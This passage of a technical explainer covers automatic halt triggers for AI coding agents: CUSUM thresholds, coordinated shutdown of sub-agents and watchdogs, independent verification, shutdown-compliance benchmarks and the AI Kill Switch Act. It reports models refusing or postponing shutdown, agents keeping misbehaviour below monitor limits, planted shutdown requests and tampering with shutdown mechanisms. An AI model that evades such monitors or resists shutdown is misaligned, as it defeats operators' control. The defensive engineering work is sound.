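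If each of the 25 false halts costs $200 in staff time and lost work, the total is $5,000 a year. The trigger pays for itself if the one true halt prevents more than $5,000 of damage. If a real case came only once in ten years, the halt would have to prevent more than $50,000. The damage prevented is what would have happened between the automatic halt and the time when somebody would have noticed the problem anyway, which may be days later for an agent that runs overnight or at weekends.

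The company can use the same method to decide whether a stricter threshold is worthwhile. Lowering the threshold from 6 to 5 causes 277 more false halts a year, at a cost of about $55,000, and catches the one real case 12 minutes sooner, so each minute saved costs about $4,500. That would have been well worth paying at Knight Capital, which lost about $10 million a minute, but it is too much for a coding agent whose forbidden requests the gateway already refuses.

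This calculation leaves out the effect on staff. A person who has approved 25 restarts after harmless halts will expect the next halt to be harmless, and may approve the restart without reading the blocked requests. The company would then lose most of the trigger's benefit even though the trigger had worked. It could reduce this risk by having a second person review any restart in which the blocked addresses don't match a familiar pattern, such as a broken download link.

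### A running total instead of a window

A rule that judges each window separately discards information. With a threshold of 6, it treats a window with five blocked requests the same as an empty one, even if the windows before it also had five. In the university lecture slides *SPC slides 7*, Bourazas makes the same point about factory quality control: looking only at the latest observation works for large, sudden changes, but accumulated evidence reveals a small, lasting change much faster.

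The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total that rises with each event and falls steadily in between. E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, introduced it in 1954 in *Continuous Inspection Schemes*. In the version for Poisson counts, which Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, set out for disease surveillance, the total after interval t is

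Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Yₜ − k)

where Yₜ is the number of events in the interval and k is a fixed amount to subtract each time. An alarm follows when the total passes a limit h. The standard choice of k lies between the normal rate λ₀ and the rate to detect, λ₁:

k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁ / λ₀)

For the company this is 18 / ln 10, or 7.8 an hour, which is 0.13 a minute.

The formula for k comes from the sequential probability ratio test that Abraham Wald published in 1945. After each observation, the test calculates how much more probable the data would be under one hypothesis than under the other, and it stops when that ratio is large or small enough. In the example, each blocked request is ten times more probable from a misbehaving agent than from a normal one, and 7.7 minutes without a blocked request reduce the ratio by a factor of ten. Each point in the total represents a factor of ten, so a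 total of 5 corresponds to a ratio of 100,000 to 1 for the data since the total was last zero.

Wald's test can also end by concluding that the agent is healthy. A trigger needs to keep testing, since a healthy agent may go wrong an hour later. Page's method does keep testing, and its running total never falls below zero, so months of good behaviour don't offset later evidence of a fault.

The gateway knows the time of each request, so the company can update the total at every blocked request instead of at fixed intervals. The program subtracts 0.13 for each minute since the previous request, stops at zero if necessary, and adds 1. It halts the agent when the total reaches 5. Here is a run in which an agent makes one ordinary blocked request at 9:30 and then, from 10:00, one every four minutes:

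| Time of request | Left of the old total | New total |
|---|---|---|
| 9:30 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10:00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10:04 | 0.48 | 1.48 |
| 10:08 | 0.96 | 1.96 |
| 10:12 | 1.44 | 2.44 |
| 10:16 to 10:28 | rises by 0.48 each time | 4.36 at 10:28 |
| 10:32 | 3.84 | 4.84 |
| 10:36 | 4.32 | 5.32: halt |

The sliding 15-minute window never contains more than four of these requests, so it would never halt this agent.

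The company no longer has to choose one window, because the total reacts to a fast burst within minutes and to a slower rise over an hour or two. The next table gives the average delay at three rates of misbehaviour, assuming steady Poisson traffic. The sliding-window figures are approximate.

| Rule | False halts a year | Delay at 10 requests an hour | At 20 an hour | At 60 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
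| 6 in a fixed 15 minutes | 25 | 6 hours | 39 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 6 in a sliding 15 minutes | 127 | 2.2 hours | 24 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 10 in a fixed hour | 20 | 1.8 hours | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| CUSUM with a limit of 5 | 28 | 1.6 hours | 24 minutes | 6 minutes |

The CUSUM is as fast as the sliding window and causes less than a quarter as many false halts. Its limit also doesn't have to be a whole number. Each point added to the limit cuts false halts to about a tenth of their previous number and adds about five minutes to the time it takes to detect an agent making 20 requests an hour.

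This good result has a theoretical explanation. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the method to detecting when a language model starts to make things up, notes that statisticians have proved lower bounds on the delay for a given rate of false alarms, and that CUSUM attains these bounds as false alarms become rare. The guarantee applies when the designer knows how the data behave before and after the change, but the company has only a rough knowledge of the behaviour before it and must guess the behaviour after it.

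A bad guess can delay a halt. An agent making 7 blocked requests an hour is misbehaving by any reasonable standard, but the total loses 7.8 points an hour and so has no upward trend. Chance bursts of requests would eventually trigger a halt, but perhaps much later. *Many Steps into One* (2026), a study of how agents reuse earlier reasoning, points out that published analyses of badly tuned CUSUMs mostly assume that the total rises after the change.

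A 24-hour limit can cover this gap, but the limit of 60 considered earlier is too low at these rates. A normal agent makes 48 blocked requests a day on average and reaches 60 by chance on about one day in 19, so the fleet would have two or three false halts a day. With a limit of 80 and a count that restarts each day, the fleet would have less than one false halt in three years.

After a restart, quality engineers sometimes start the total halfway to the limit instead of at zero, so that an unrepaired fault shows up sooner. In an example in Knoth's *Compute ARLs of Poisson CUSUM control charts*, the documentation of a free program that calculates the average time to an alarm, this head start shortens that time from 438 intervals to 333. The company could start a restarted agent's total at 2.5, but this would cause slightly more false halts soon after restarts.

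### Triggers that judge behaviour

Some triggers use a count, such as the number of blocked requests, and two engineers with the same log and definition will get the same result. Other triggers depend on a judgement about how the agent is doing, for example whether it is stuck. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, tested several triggers of this second kind on recordings of coding agents working on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs.

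One group of triggers used a program that models 18 emotions. For each of the agent's actions, it estimates what a human developer would feel in the agent's place, on a scale from 0 to 1. One trigger called for a pause when estimated frustration reached 0.7, and two others used similar thresholds. Modgil ran them on five recordings of 28 to 59 actions without tuning the thresholds to the results. In all five, estimated frustration passed 0.7 between the 12th and the 21st action and stayed above it to the end. The three triggers fired on roughly 39 to 83 percent of all actions.

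Modgil calls this the saturation trap because the trigger becomes a permanent alarm. For a termination trigger, the first firing matters more because it ends the run. The frustration trigger would have halted all five agents by the 21st action, including one that went on to fix its bug in 56 actions.

The paper first attributed the saturation to agents showing no sign of recovery, but Modgil withdraws that explanation in a corrected version. A programming error had stopped frustration from fading between actions, and none of the eight rules that translated actions into emotions could lower it. The agents used language that suggested recovery in 21 of 218 steps, but the program could not register it. The firing rates are still evidence about a total that can only rise, but not about the agents' behaviour.

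Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, then repeated the experiment on 20 recordings with fading turned on, so that frustration lost half its excess every 150 seconds. The result depended almost entirely on the time between actions. At one second or less, all 20 runs ended in a permanent alarm. At 60 seconds, frustration reached the threshold in only one run, and at 150 seconds or more it did so in none. In five live runs with a small, fast model, the median interval was 1.5 seconds, well inside the range that produces a permanent alarm. Slower models and larger projects could have intervals anywhere from the shortest to the longest tested.

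For comparison, Modgil ran a CUSUM on the agents' errors that subtracted a fixed amount per action (k = 0.10) instead of fading with time. Its results were identical at every speed, but it fired far too often, about 26 times a run. The agents' error rates ranged from 9 to 64 percent of actions, so the total kept rising in nearly every run despite the subtraction. A CUSUM with k set near or below the ordinary error rate will eventually halt almost everything.

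The company's own CUSUM subtracts 0.13 per minute, so it is also sensitive to the agents' speed. If the company changed to a model that works half as fast, a misbehaving agent might make 10 blocked requests an hour instead of 20, and the average delay would rise from 24 minutes to 1.6 hours. The company could keep subtracting per minute and recalculate k whenever the agents' usual speed changes. This is better than subtracting per step, which would let an agent lower its total by taking harmless steps.

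In Modgil's first study, language models also served as judges. They read the 56-action recording and decided at each action whether to pause the agent, make it reflect or ask it to clarify something. The smallest model never intervened. Larger ones did, and Modgil compared their choices with a human annotator's using the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of labelled moments the judge found. A perfect score is 1.

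The paper's abstract gives scores of about 0.17 to 0.40 for the larger models, but the values in its results table range from 0.09 to 0.22. Several combinations produced no correct alarms. In the table's best result, the judge raised 13 alarms and matched two of the annotator's five labelled actions. An earlier run of the same judge with the same settings had scored 0.55, so a single score is unreliable. According to Modgil, the best-performing OpenAI model costs about 90 times as much as the smallest.

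People did not agree with each other either. Three annotators with the same instructions labelled the same 56 actions, and marked 8, 6 and 15 of them as places to intervene. No action was marked by all three, and only six were marked by two. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.047 for where to intervene. Researchers often want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. The annotators used "pause", the label closest to a halt, for four, one and zero actions.

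This result comes from three annotators judging one recording, in which the agent did nothing dangerous. Annotators would probably agree far more about an agent that was deleting a customer's database. The result still matters for triggers meant to catch confusion or lack of progress. If people can't agree on when the agent should have stopped, nobody can count false and missed halts or set a threshold on a sound basis. It makes more sense to use such judgements to alert a person, and to reserve automatic halts for events that two people would count the same way.

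Some triggers fall in between, such as Claude Code's limits of 3 and 20. The count is exact, but each event counted is a model's verdict on whether an action is dangerous. That is a narrower question than when to intervene, and easier to check afterwards. However, the errors may not be independent. *Many Steps into One* cites research finding that language models' errors are correlated and that models used as judges are noisy. A reviewer that wrongly blocks one action may well block the agent's next attempt at the same thing, so three mistaken blocks in a row are more likely than they would be if the errors were independent.

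### Real traffic comes in bursts

The calculations for the company assume that blocked requests arrive independently, but real requests often don't. An installer that can't reach one server tries another, and a page of documentation may contain several forbidden links. The rule that merges repeated requests within ten seconds helps only when they go to the same address.

Even mild clustering makes false halts much more frequent. Suppose that a normal agent still makes 2 blocked requests an hour on average, but always in pairs. Three pairs in 15 minutes then trigger a halt, and the fixed-window rule with a threshold of 6 produces about ten false halts a day instead of one every 15 days. Differences between agents also increase false halts. If half of the fleet makes 1 blocked request an hour and the other half makes 3, the average is still 2, but false halts become more than four times as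 frequent.

CUSUM has the same problem. Heidema and colleagues warn that correlation over time generally makes it more sensitive and can increase false alarms. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a monitor for language models should perhaps look for changes in how each observation depends on earlier ones, which would allow for bursts. This is sensible in theory, but the company would need a good model of its agents' normal behavior and would have to explain that model to an auditor.

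It is simpler to calibrate the rule on recorded traffic. The company records the gateway's counts for several weeks, applies each candidate rule to the recording and counts the halts it would have caused. This needs no assumption about the distribution, because the recording already contains the bursts. The Poisson formula is still useful for deciding which rules to try first.

A recording of normal work can still mislead if it is too short. If a rule produces no false halts in 30 days of recorded traffic, the true rate could still be as high as 36 a year, at 95 percent confidence. The uncertainty is greater for a new type of agent. One agent watched for one day might make 48 blocked requests, an average of 2 an hour, but that count is consistent with a true average of up to 2.5. Under the fixed-window rule with a threshold of 6, a fleet of 50 agents would have about 3.4 times as many false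 halts at 2.5 an hour as at 2.

When Heidema and colleagues set the limit from an estimated average as if it were exact, the time between false alarms fell short of the target in 40 to 60 percent of their simulations. For very rare events, even 1,000 observations left a large error. They correct for this by calculating the limit from a cautious upper estimate of the normal rate, which makes detection slower.

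They tried both approaches on records of travellers who had caught chikungunya, a disease spread by mosquitoes, in 86 countries. The ordinary limit raised 26 alarms, of which 14 were true. The cautious limit raised 10, of which 9 were true. The share of true alarms rose from 54 to 90 percent, but the cautious limit removed five true alarms as well as eleven false ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed outbreak does. Both shares are much higher than the company's, where only about 4 percent of halts would be true, mainly because outbreaks in 86 countries over seven years are common compared with one bad agent a year.

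The recording may also contain misbehaviour that nobody noticed, which would push the threshold too high. Heidema and colleagues left out the Caribbean because it had a major outbreak during the baseline years. The company should similarly review the busiest hours in its recording before treating them as normal. It should also recalibrate after changing the model, tools or approved addresses, since each change can alter the normal rate. If that rate rises from 2 to 3 blocked requests an hour, the fixed-window rule produces nine times as many false halts.

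The company needs examples of misbehaviour to estimate how often its trigger will miss a halt, because records of normal work can't show this. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) fits its alarms only on healthy runs, which avoids the need to label failures beforehand. The company can choose its threshold this way too, but the misbehaving rate of 20 an hour is then still a guess. Replaying recorded incidents, which a later section covers, is one way to check that rate.

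### Agents that adapt to the limit

Calibrating a threshold also relies on misbehaviour looking the same after the company introduces the trigger. An agent that knows or infers the limit may keep its misbehaviour below it, and the detection rates in the tables would then no longer apply. Better statistics don't solve this, because any rule that allows some normal activity also allows the same amount of unwanted activity.

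One response is to measure several different quantities. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* runs a CUSUM on each of several channels of an agent's behaviour. The company could add the volume of data leaving the network, the number of files deleted and the number of sub-agents started. An agent that stays below one limit may have to do more of something else, and keeping every measurement normal restricts what it can achieve. The signals should also come from different sensors, because counts from a single gateway all fail if that gateway fails.

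If any one signal can halt the agent, four CUSUMs with 28 false halts a year each would cause about 112 a year in total. Raising each limit by 0.6 points brings the total back to 28, if the other signals behave like the first, and adds about three minutes to the delay. Requiring two signals at once would reduce false halts much further, but an agent could then avoid a halt by keeping just one of them low.

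The other reply is a hard limit with no window, for acts that must never occur, such as attempting to change the trigger's settings, delete backups or read another customer's passwords. The threshold is one, so an agent has no permitted amount to stay within. Nobody has to estimate a normal rate, and the agent's speed doesn't matter. Modgil similarly points out that systems that check every action against a rule can't fall into the saturation trap, because they don't accumulate a total.

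Hard limits work only for acts that software can recognise exactly. If the 50 agents each take ten steps a minute, the fleet takes 720,000 steps a day, and a rule that wrongly matches one step in a million causes a false halt about every day and a half. A model that wrongly flagged 0.4 percent of steps, the error rate Anthropic measured for its reviewer on harmless actions, would cause 2,880 false halts a day. The list of forbidden acts therefore has to be short and precise. Where possible, the system should also block the act, because halting an agent after it has deleted the backups is too late.

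## What counts as a successful halt

When the example company's trigger fires, the hosting platform shuts the agent down and reports that it has done so. That report doesn't show that the halt succeeded. A program that the agent launched may still be copying files on another server, or the agent's access key may still open the company's databases. Anyone who tests the trigger needs a pass condition, written beforehand, that specifies what must have stopped, how quickly, and who checks. The company's version has three parts:

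- The agent, its sub-agents and every program they started have ended. Their access keys no longer work, and nothing they scheduled can start.
- All of this happens within 60 seconds of the blocked request that reaches the threshold.
- A separate program confirms it within five minutes, without relying on the platform's report.

If the separate program can't confirm one of these points, the company counts the halt as failed.

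### Six ways to stop an agent

People use "halt" or "shutdown" for at least six different actions, and each of them can leave something running.

| Action | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Block an action | One request | The agent, which can try another way |
| Pause the agent | New steps by the agent | Programs it has already started, and the agent itself once someone resumes it |
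| Revoke its credentials | New access to systems that check its keys | Work on its own machine, and connections that are already open |
| End its process | The agent's software on one machine | Sub-agents, and programs on other machines |
| Stop inference (the running of the model) | All new output from the model | Programs and schedules that the agent has set up |
| Withdraw the service | Every customer's access to the model | The same programs and schedules |

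The last two actions affect far more people than the others, but they don't necessarily stop more of one agent's work. If the company's model supplier stopped inference, all 50 agents would stop working, but a script that one of them had started would keep copying files. Shutting down that agent's virtual machine would end the script, if the script was running there, and leave the other 49 agents working.

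Revoking an agent's credentials may also fail to stop it immediately, because many services check a key only when a connection opens. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that in long chains of delegated work, a revocation has to interrupt agents mid-task, since a check at the start comes too early. The company's gateway therefore cuts the agent's connections at the same time as the platform cancels its keys.

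Pausing is useful when investigators want to examine the agent's memory, which ending the process may destroy. However, a paused agent can resume, so a pause doesn't meet the company's pass condition. Rollback, which means undoing what the agent did, is separate from halting. The same report recommends that human reviewers have the authority to roll back actions an agent has prepared, as well as to stop the agent. The company halts first and decides about rollback later, because a hurried rollback could delete good work or evidence.

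### Work that outlives the agent

Suppose one of the 50 agents has been working overnight. It has assigned a sub-agent to write tests, scheduled a clean-up for 3 a.m., launched a program on a shared build server and saved instructions for later in a notes file that other agents read. It has also set up a watchdog, a program that starts a new task if it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Ending the agent's process would leave the sub-agent, the clean-up, the build server program and the notes in place, and would cause the watchdog to start its new task.

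*Safe AI Evaluation* proposes a procedure called coordinated shutdown for such cases. The paper deals with agents under test, but the procedure applies equally well to deployed agents. The environment, rather than the agent, keeps a record of everything each agent starts, delegates or schedules, and of the permissions involved. When a stopping condition is met, a controller uses the record to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. It also disables saved instructions and changed settings that could restart the work. If other agents have already acted on those instructions, the controller may have to stop their work too.

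The controller must disable the watchdog's task before stopping the agent, or the halt will trigger new work. If the agent runs a service that people depend on, a trusted replacement must take over before the controller stops the agent.

This procedure relies on a complete record. An agent that can directly edit the schedule on a shared server can create a job or a watchdog that isn't in the record. The best remedy is to let agents start work only through the hosting platform, which labels every process and schedule with the task it belongs to. Where the record has gaps, the controller has to stop other agents' work as well. For example, if ten agents use the build server and nobody knows which program belongs to which agent, all ten lose their work.

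Before the controller does anything else, the company also has the gateway cut the network connections of every machine the agent has used. An unrecorded watchdog may still start its task, but the task can't reach anything outside the machine. This is quicker than searching for every watchdog first, and it works even if the search would have missed one.

Shutting down an agent cannot recall a message already sent outside the company or reverse a change to somebody else's system, so the pass condition covers only what the company controls. A person has to deal with the outside effects.

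### Shutting down sub-agents

The simplest way to stop sub-agents is for the coordinating agent that started them to pass on the shutdown command, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls recursive shutdown. This works well when the coordinating agent is functioning normally, for example when somebody cancels a task. It is unreliable when the coordinating agent has crashed or is misbehaving, because it may never send the command. For a safety trigger, the controller should send the command directly to every sub-agent.

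Time-limited permissions are the fallback for sub-agents that miss the command, but how long those sub-agents keep running depends on what renews the permissions. If each permission lasts two minutes and every agent renews those of the sub-agents below it, the coordinating agent's sub-agents can run for up to two minutes after it stops, and they can renew the next level's permissions just before their own expire. A sub-agent four levels down could keep running for eight minutes. The company instead has the trigger's logic renew every permission, so all levels expire within two minutes. It also applies the same time limit to programs that agents launch, since an ordinary script has no permission to expire unless the platform gives it one.

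### Who checks

The hosting platform's own report is weak evidence that a halt succeeded. The platform may report that it sent the command, or that the machine no longer appears in its list, while something is still running. *Safe AI Evaluation* assigns the job of confirming a halt to an independent verifier, which looks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. Neither the agents nor the software that carried out the halt can change the verifier's criteria or records.

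A verifier can be simple software even when the agent is highly capable. The paper points out that checking a specific safety condition can be much easier than solving the task the agent was working on. For example, a verifier can check whether a process is running without understanding what the process was for.

The company's verifier runs on its own machine and makes four checks. It searches the servers for processes with the halted task's label, reads the schedules, looks for traffic from the agent's machines at the gateway, and tries to log in with the agent's old key, which should fail. The first check would miss processes without a label, but the traffic check can catch some of these.

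A verifier is more useful when it is independent of the platform. Suppose the platform wrongly reports success once in 200 halts, and an independent verifier misses one in 20 of those errors. A failed halt would then pass as a success once in 4,000 halts. A verifier that only read the platform's status page would miss all of the errors, and the rate would stay at one in 200.

Even a good verifier confirms only the conditions it checks, at the time it checks them. For example, a clean-up job scheduled for 3 a.m. isn't running three minutes after an evening halt, so the halt would pass if the verifier also missed the job in the schedules. The company repeats the checks after 24 hours, which catches nightly jobs but not weekly ones. It also needs to review the verifier whenever it changes its servers or its key system, because the old checks may no longer cover the right places.

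According to the paper, verification shouldn't delay an urgent halt. The company's gateway and platform act at once, and when they have finished, the verifier checks what is still running.

### A time budget

The time from the start of the unwanted behaviour to a confirmed halt has four stages. The limits below are illustrative, except for the detection delay, which comes from the earlier calculation for an agent making 20 blocked requests an hour.

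| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The agent's blocked requests accumulate until they reach the threshold | 24 minutes on average |
| Decision | The gateway's count reaches the logic, which compares it with the threshold | 5 seconds |
| Command | The gateway cuts the network within 5 seconds, and the platform ends the agent and its related work | 55 seconds |
| Verification | The verifier makes its four checks | 4 minutes |

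An agent that takes ten steps a minute takes about 240 steps during detection and at most ten during the decision and command stages. Halving the 55 seconds those two stages take would save fewer than five steps, so the company would do better to improve its detection. With the hard limits described earlier, detection takes almost no time, so the decision and command stages account for nearly all the delay and are the ones worth shortening.

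The 60-second clock starts at the blocked request that reaches the threshold. If it started when the logic sent its command, a test would pass even if the count had arrived ten minutes late. The limit also applies to each halt separately, because an average can hide a long delay. Nine halts of 10 seconds and one of 10 minutes average just over a minute.

The budget must also cover halting the whole fleet. If the platform takes five seconds to shut down one agent and handles them one at a time, halting all 50 takes 250 seconds. A test on a single agent would not reveal this delay. When the trigger fires because the heartbeat has stopped, the two-minute grace period is added to the budget, so the agents stop up to three minutes after the signal was lost.

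### Asking an agent to stop

In the halts described so far, the platform ends the agent whether or not the model cooperates. Another kind of test records how the agent responds when asked to stop. *ShutdownMod* defines such a shutdown test by five elements, ⟨T, Γ, A, σ, τ⟩: a task T, a recording Γ of an agent working on it, the agent A under test, a shutdown request σ, and the point τ in the recording, from 0 to 1, at which the request appears. The software cuts the recording at τ, inserts the request and waits for a reply. The agent can stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask the software to check the request's digital signature, which shows whether the trusted operator sent it.

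The study used six requests: a plain instruction to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer, a production failure that needs the computing resources, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task and a warning that the token budget was nearly spent. It tested each request on seven models at ten points per task, using 50 tasks from each of three collections, for a total of 63,000 planned tests. The collections were SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions of developers working with coding agents).

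In the next table, the first figure is the percentage of replies in which the agent refused, postponed or kept working. The second is the percentage in which it registered a stop.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 / 97.4 | 11.7 / 73.9 | 6.1 / 89.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 / 87.6 | 8.5 / 71.5 | 1.7 / 97.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 / 96.3 | 3.9 / 94.1 | 1.8 / 93.1 |
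| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 / 99.2 | 1.1 / 98.8 | 0.0 / 100.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 0.4 / 99.4 | 0.0 / 98.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 / 100.0 | 0.3 / 99.7 | 0.0 / 98.0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 / 97.1 | 0.0 / 93.9 | 0.0 / 99.9 |

The resistance rate and the stop rate often add up to less than 100 percent, because some replies neither stopped nor continued the task. Fable 5 never resisted on Terminal-Bench 2 but registered a stop in only 93.9 percent of replies. Some of the remaining replies may have been badly formatted attempts to stop, since an agent that only wrote that it was stopping would not have registered a stop. The paper uses the resistance rate as its main measure, which is reasonable for a study of resistance, but an operator who relies on the agent to stop needs the stop rate.

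For some models, compliance depended heavily on how the request was worded. Qwen failed to comply with 18.2 percent of plain stop instructions on SWE-chat but only 1 percent of task cancellations. Some of this non-compliance came from confusion about the commands. The agent accepted the request and then chose "postpone" in 46 percent of all non-compliant replies to the plain instruction on SWE-chat for which the study has a reason. In a less excusable case, Kimi confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine but postponed it because it had not yet submitted its finished work.

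Without the signature check, non-compliance on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 11.7 to 47.5 percent for Qwen and from 0 to 23 percent for Fable 5. An agent that can't tell who sent a shutdown request risks either refusing a genuine one or obeying a fake one. When the researchers hid a shutdown request in files or query results that the agent would read, Gemini stopped in 26 of 32 runs and Fable 5 in one.

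### What a compliance score can't certify

*ShutdownMod* measures how readily a model stops when asked, which is useful for comparing models or versions, but it provides almost no evidence of whether the company's trigger works. The models replied to recordings, and the software blocked any command they proposed. When a model chose to stop, no process ended, no key expired and no sub-agent shut down. *ShutdownMod* notes that such a reply doesn't establish a lasting shutdown of the process. A model that refused every request to stop could still pass the company's test if the platform shut down its machine and the verifier found nothing left.

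The score also misses agents that prevent the request from arriving. The paper acknowledges that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would score as fully compliant, and it cites earlier experiments in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. Other models, acting as judges, put the average probability that a transcript came from an evaluation at 95 percent for SWE-bench and 98 percent for Terminal-Bench. The average for SWE-chat was lower, at 79 percent, which was about the same as for transcripts of ordinary use.

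Even an excellent score for a single agent wouldn't be enough for a fleet. GPT-5.6-Sol stopped on request 99.7 percent of the time on Terminal-Bench 2. If each agent in a fleet of 50 stopped at that rate and failed independently, all 50 would stop only 86 percent of the time. Their failures would probably not be independent if they all received the same badly worded request.

A request can still make an imposed halt less disruptive. The company's gateway first cuts the network. The agent is then asked to save its work, and the platform shuts it down 20 seconds later. This lets a cooperative agent leave its files in good order. The risk is small because an uncooperative agent gains only 20 seconds on an isolated machine, but a person should read whatever it saved before another agent uses it. The request should come only after the network is cut, because an earlier one would warn a misbehaving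 agent while it still had network access.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The kill-switch bill mentioned earlier is H.R. 9917. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu's office has published a draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), dated ten days earlier. It would have the Department of Homeland Security write rules requiring companies to maintain the technical ability to:

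- stop inference
- end users' access
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shut the system down

The duty would apply to systems whose training would cost over $100 million at US cloud-computing prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The duty would not cover the example company, which only uses agents, but it might well cover the supplier of its model.

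These abilities correspond to the last rows of the table of halts. A supplier could stop inference in seconds and comply fully with the bill while a script that a customer's agent had started kept running. The operator, who controls the machines the agents work on, therefore still needs to be able to halt them.

Lieu's office describes the bill as establishing a graduated response, but under the draft the department would only have to consider requiring one. The possible measures include slowing the model, restricting its computing resources, disabling a capability, suspending the model and shutting it down. They also include moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the system, which would help where an abrupt halt could disrupt critical infrastructure.

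The draft would require a company to be able to stop its system, but not to set up automatic triggers or run routine tests. The department would verify compliance only after an emergency. If it found that a serious incident had occurred, it could order a proportionate response. The company would act "as soon as practicable" and confirm that it had, and the department would check by audit, inspection or other means. The department would also publish voluntary shutdown standards, which could recommend triggers and tests, but the draft doesn't require it to include them.

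It is also unclear whether the bill would cover an event like the Hugging Face break-in, which Lieu's office cites as a reason for the bill. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and the break-in began in an internal test of an unreleased model. The draft defines red-teaming, one form of such testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. The department could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped their controlled environment, but the bill might still not cover the model because it was unreleased.

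On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. A related Senate bill, which would require a kill switch but leave its use to the companies, has also stalled. Rand Paul blocked John Kennedy's attempt to fast-track it on 16 September. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul objected that an open-ended duty could extend to medical software. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported no consensus in early December on which of the many AI proposals could become law.

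The sponsors argue that AI systems now take actions, that they sometimes resist human intervention, and that no law requires their developers to be able to stop them. In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, also argues that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers in markets where mistakes are costly.

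Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, thinks a mandate could make companies less careful. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard instead of competing to exceed it. He also thinks it very unlikely that the government could use such a power quickly enough against a cyber intrusion.

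He is probably right about speed. The department would have to establish that an incident had occurred and consult two other parts of the government before issuing an order, which could easily take longer than the three days of the Hugging Face break-in. But the company's duty to maintain a working shutdown doesn't depend on how fast the government acts. The argument about a false baseline depends on companies doing more without a mandate, and the evidence that they would is mixed. A month after its agents' break-in, OpenAI was still only planning fully autonomous shutdown procedures.

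Thierer's warning applies to a duty that a company can meet on paper, and a measurable pass condition with regular tests would address much of it. The draft gives companies little reason to look for faults, because a technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company that never tests its kill switch may not discover a defect until it needs the switch.

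## How often a trigger should be tested

A hidden failure is a fault that stops a trigger from working but can be detected only during a test or a demand (a real occasion when the trigger should fire). The fault in Knight Capital's router stayed hidden for seven years. Testing limits how long hidden failures last, but doesn't prevent them.

### Unavailability and missed halts

Suppose that the example company's trigger suffers hidden failures at an average rate λ, and that the company runs a full test at regular intervals of length T. A full test covers the whole chain, from blocked requests at the gateway to the verifier's confirmation that everything has stopped. Just after a passed test, the trigger works. The probability that it has failed by time t is 1 − exp(−λt). Averaging this over the interval from 0 to T gives the unavailability, the share of time in which the trigger has a hidden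 failure:

U = 1 − (1 − exp(−λT)) / (λT)

When λT is small, U is close to λT/2, because a failure falls on average halfway between two tests and so stays hidden for half an interval. This approximation is too high for long intervals. With one failure a year and yearly tests, it gives 50 percent, while the full formula gives 37 percent.

The next table assumes one hidden failure a year and one demand a year, the rate at which agents in the example fleet misbehave.

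| Full test every | Unavailability | Days a year without a working trigger | Missed halts in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 37% | 134 | 3.7 |
| Half-year | 21% | 78 | 2.1 |
| Quarter | 12% | 42 | 1.2 |
| Month | 4% | 15 | 0.4 |
| Week | 1% | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| Day | 0.14% | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The last column is the unavailability multiplied by the number of demands. It includes only the halts missed because the trigger was broken, not those missed because an agent stayed below the threshold.

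The formula assumes that repairs take no time. If the company takes two days to repair each fault and lets the agents run meanwhile, unavailability rises by about 0.55 percentage points in every row. That hardly matters with monthly tests, but with daily tests the repairs would account for most of the unavailability. A company that tests daily should therefore stop its agents, or at least restrict them, until a faulty trigger works again.

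Multiplying by the number of demands also assumes that demands and failures occur independently, which is false if an agent tampers with the counter. Frequent tests give little protection against such an agent, so the company relies on the heartbeat rule and on keeping the trigger out of the agents' reach.

### Safety integrity levels

Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants use the same formula. Their main international standard, IEC 61508, grades these systems on four safety integrity levels (SIL) and uses different measures depending on how often a system has to act.

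| Level | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | High demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
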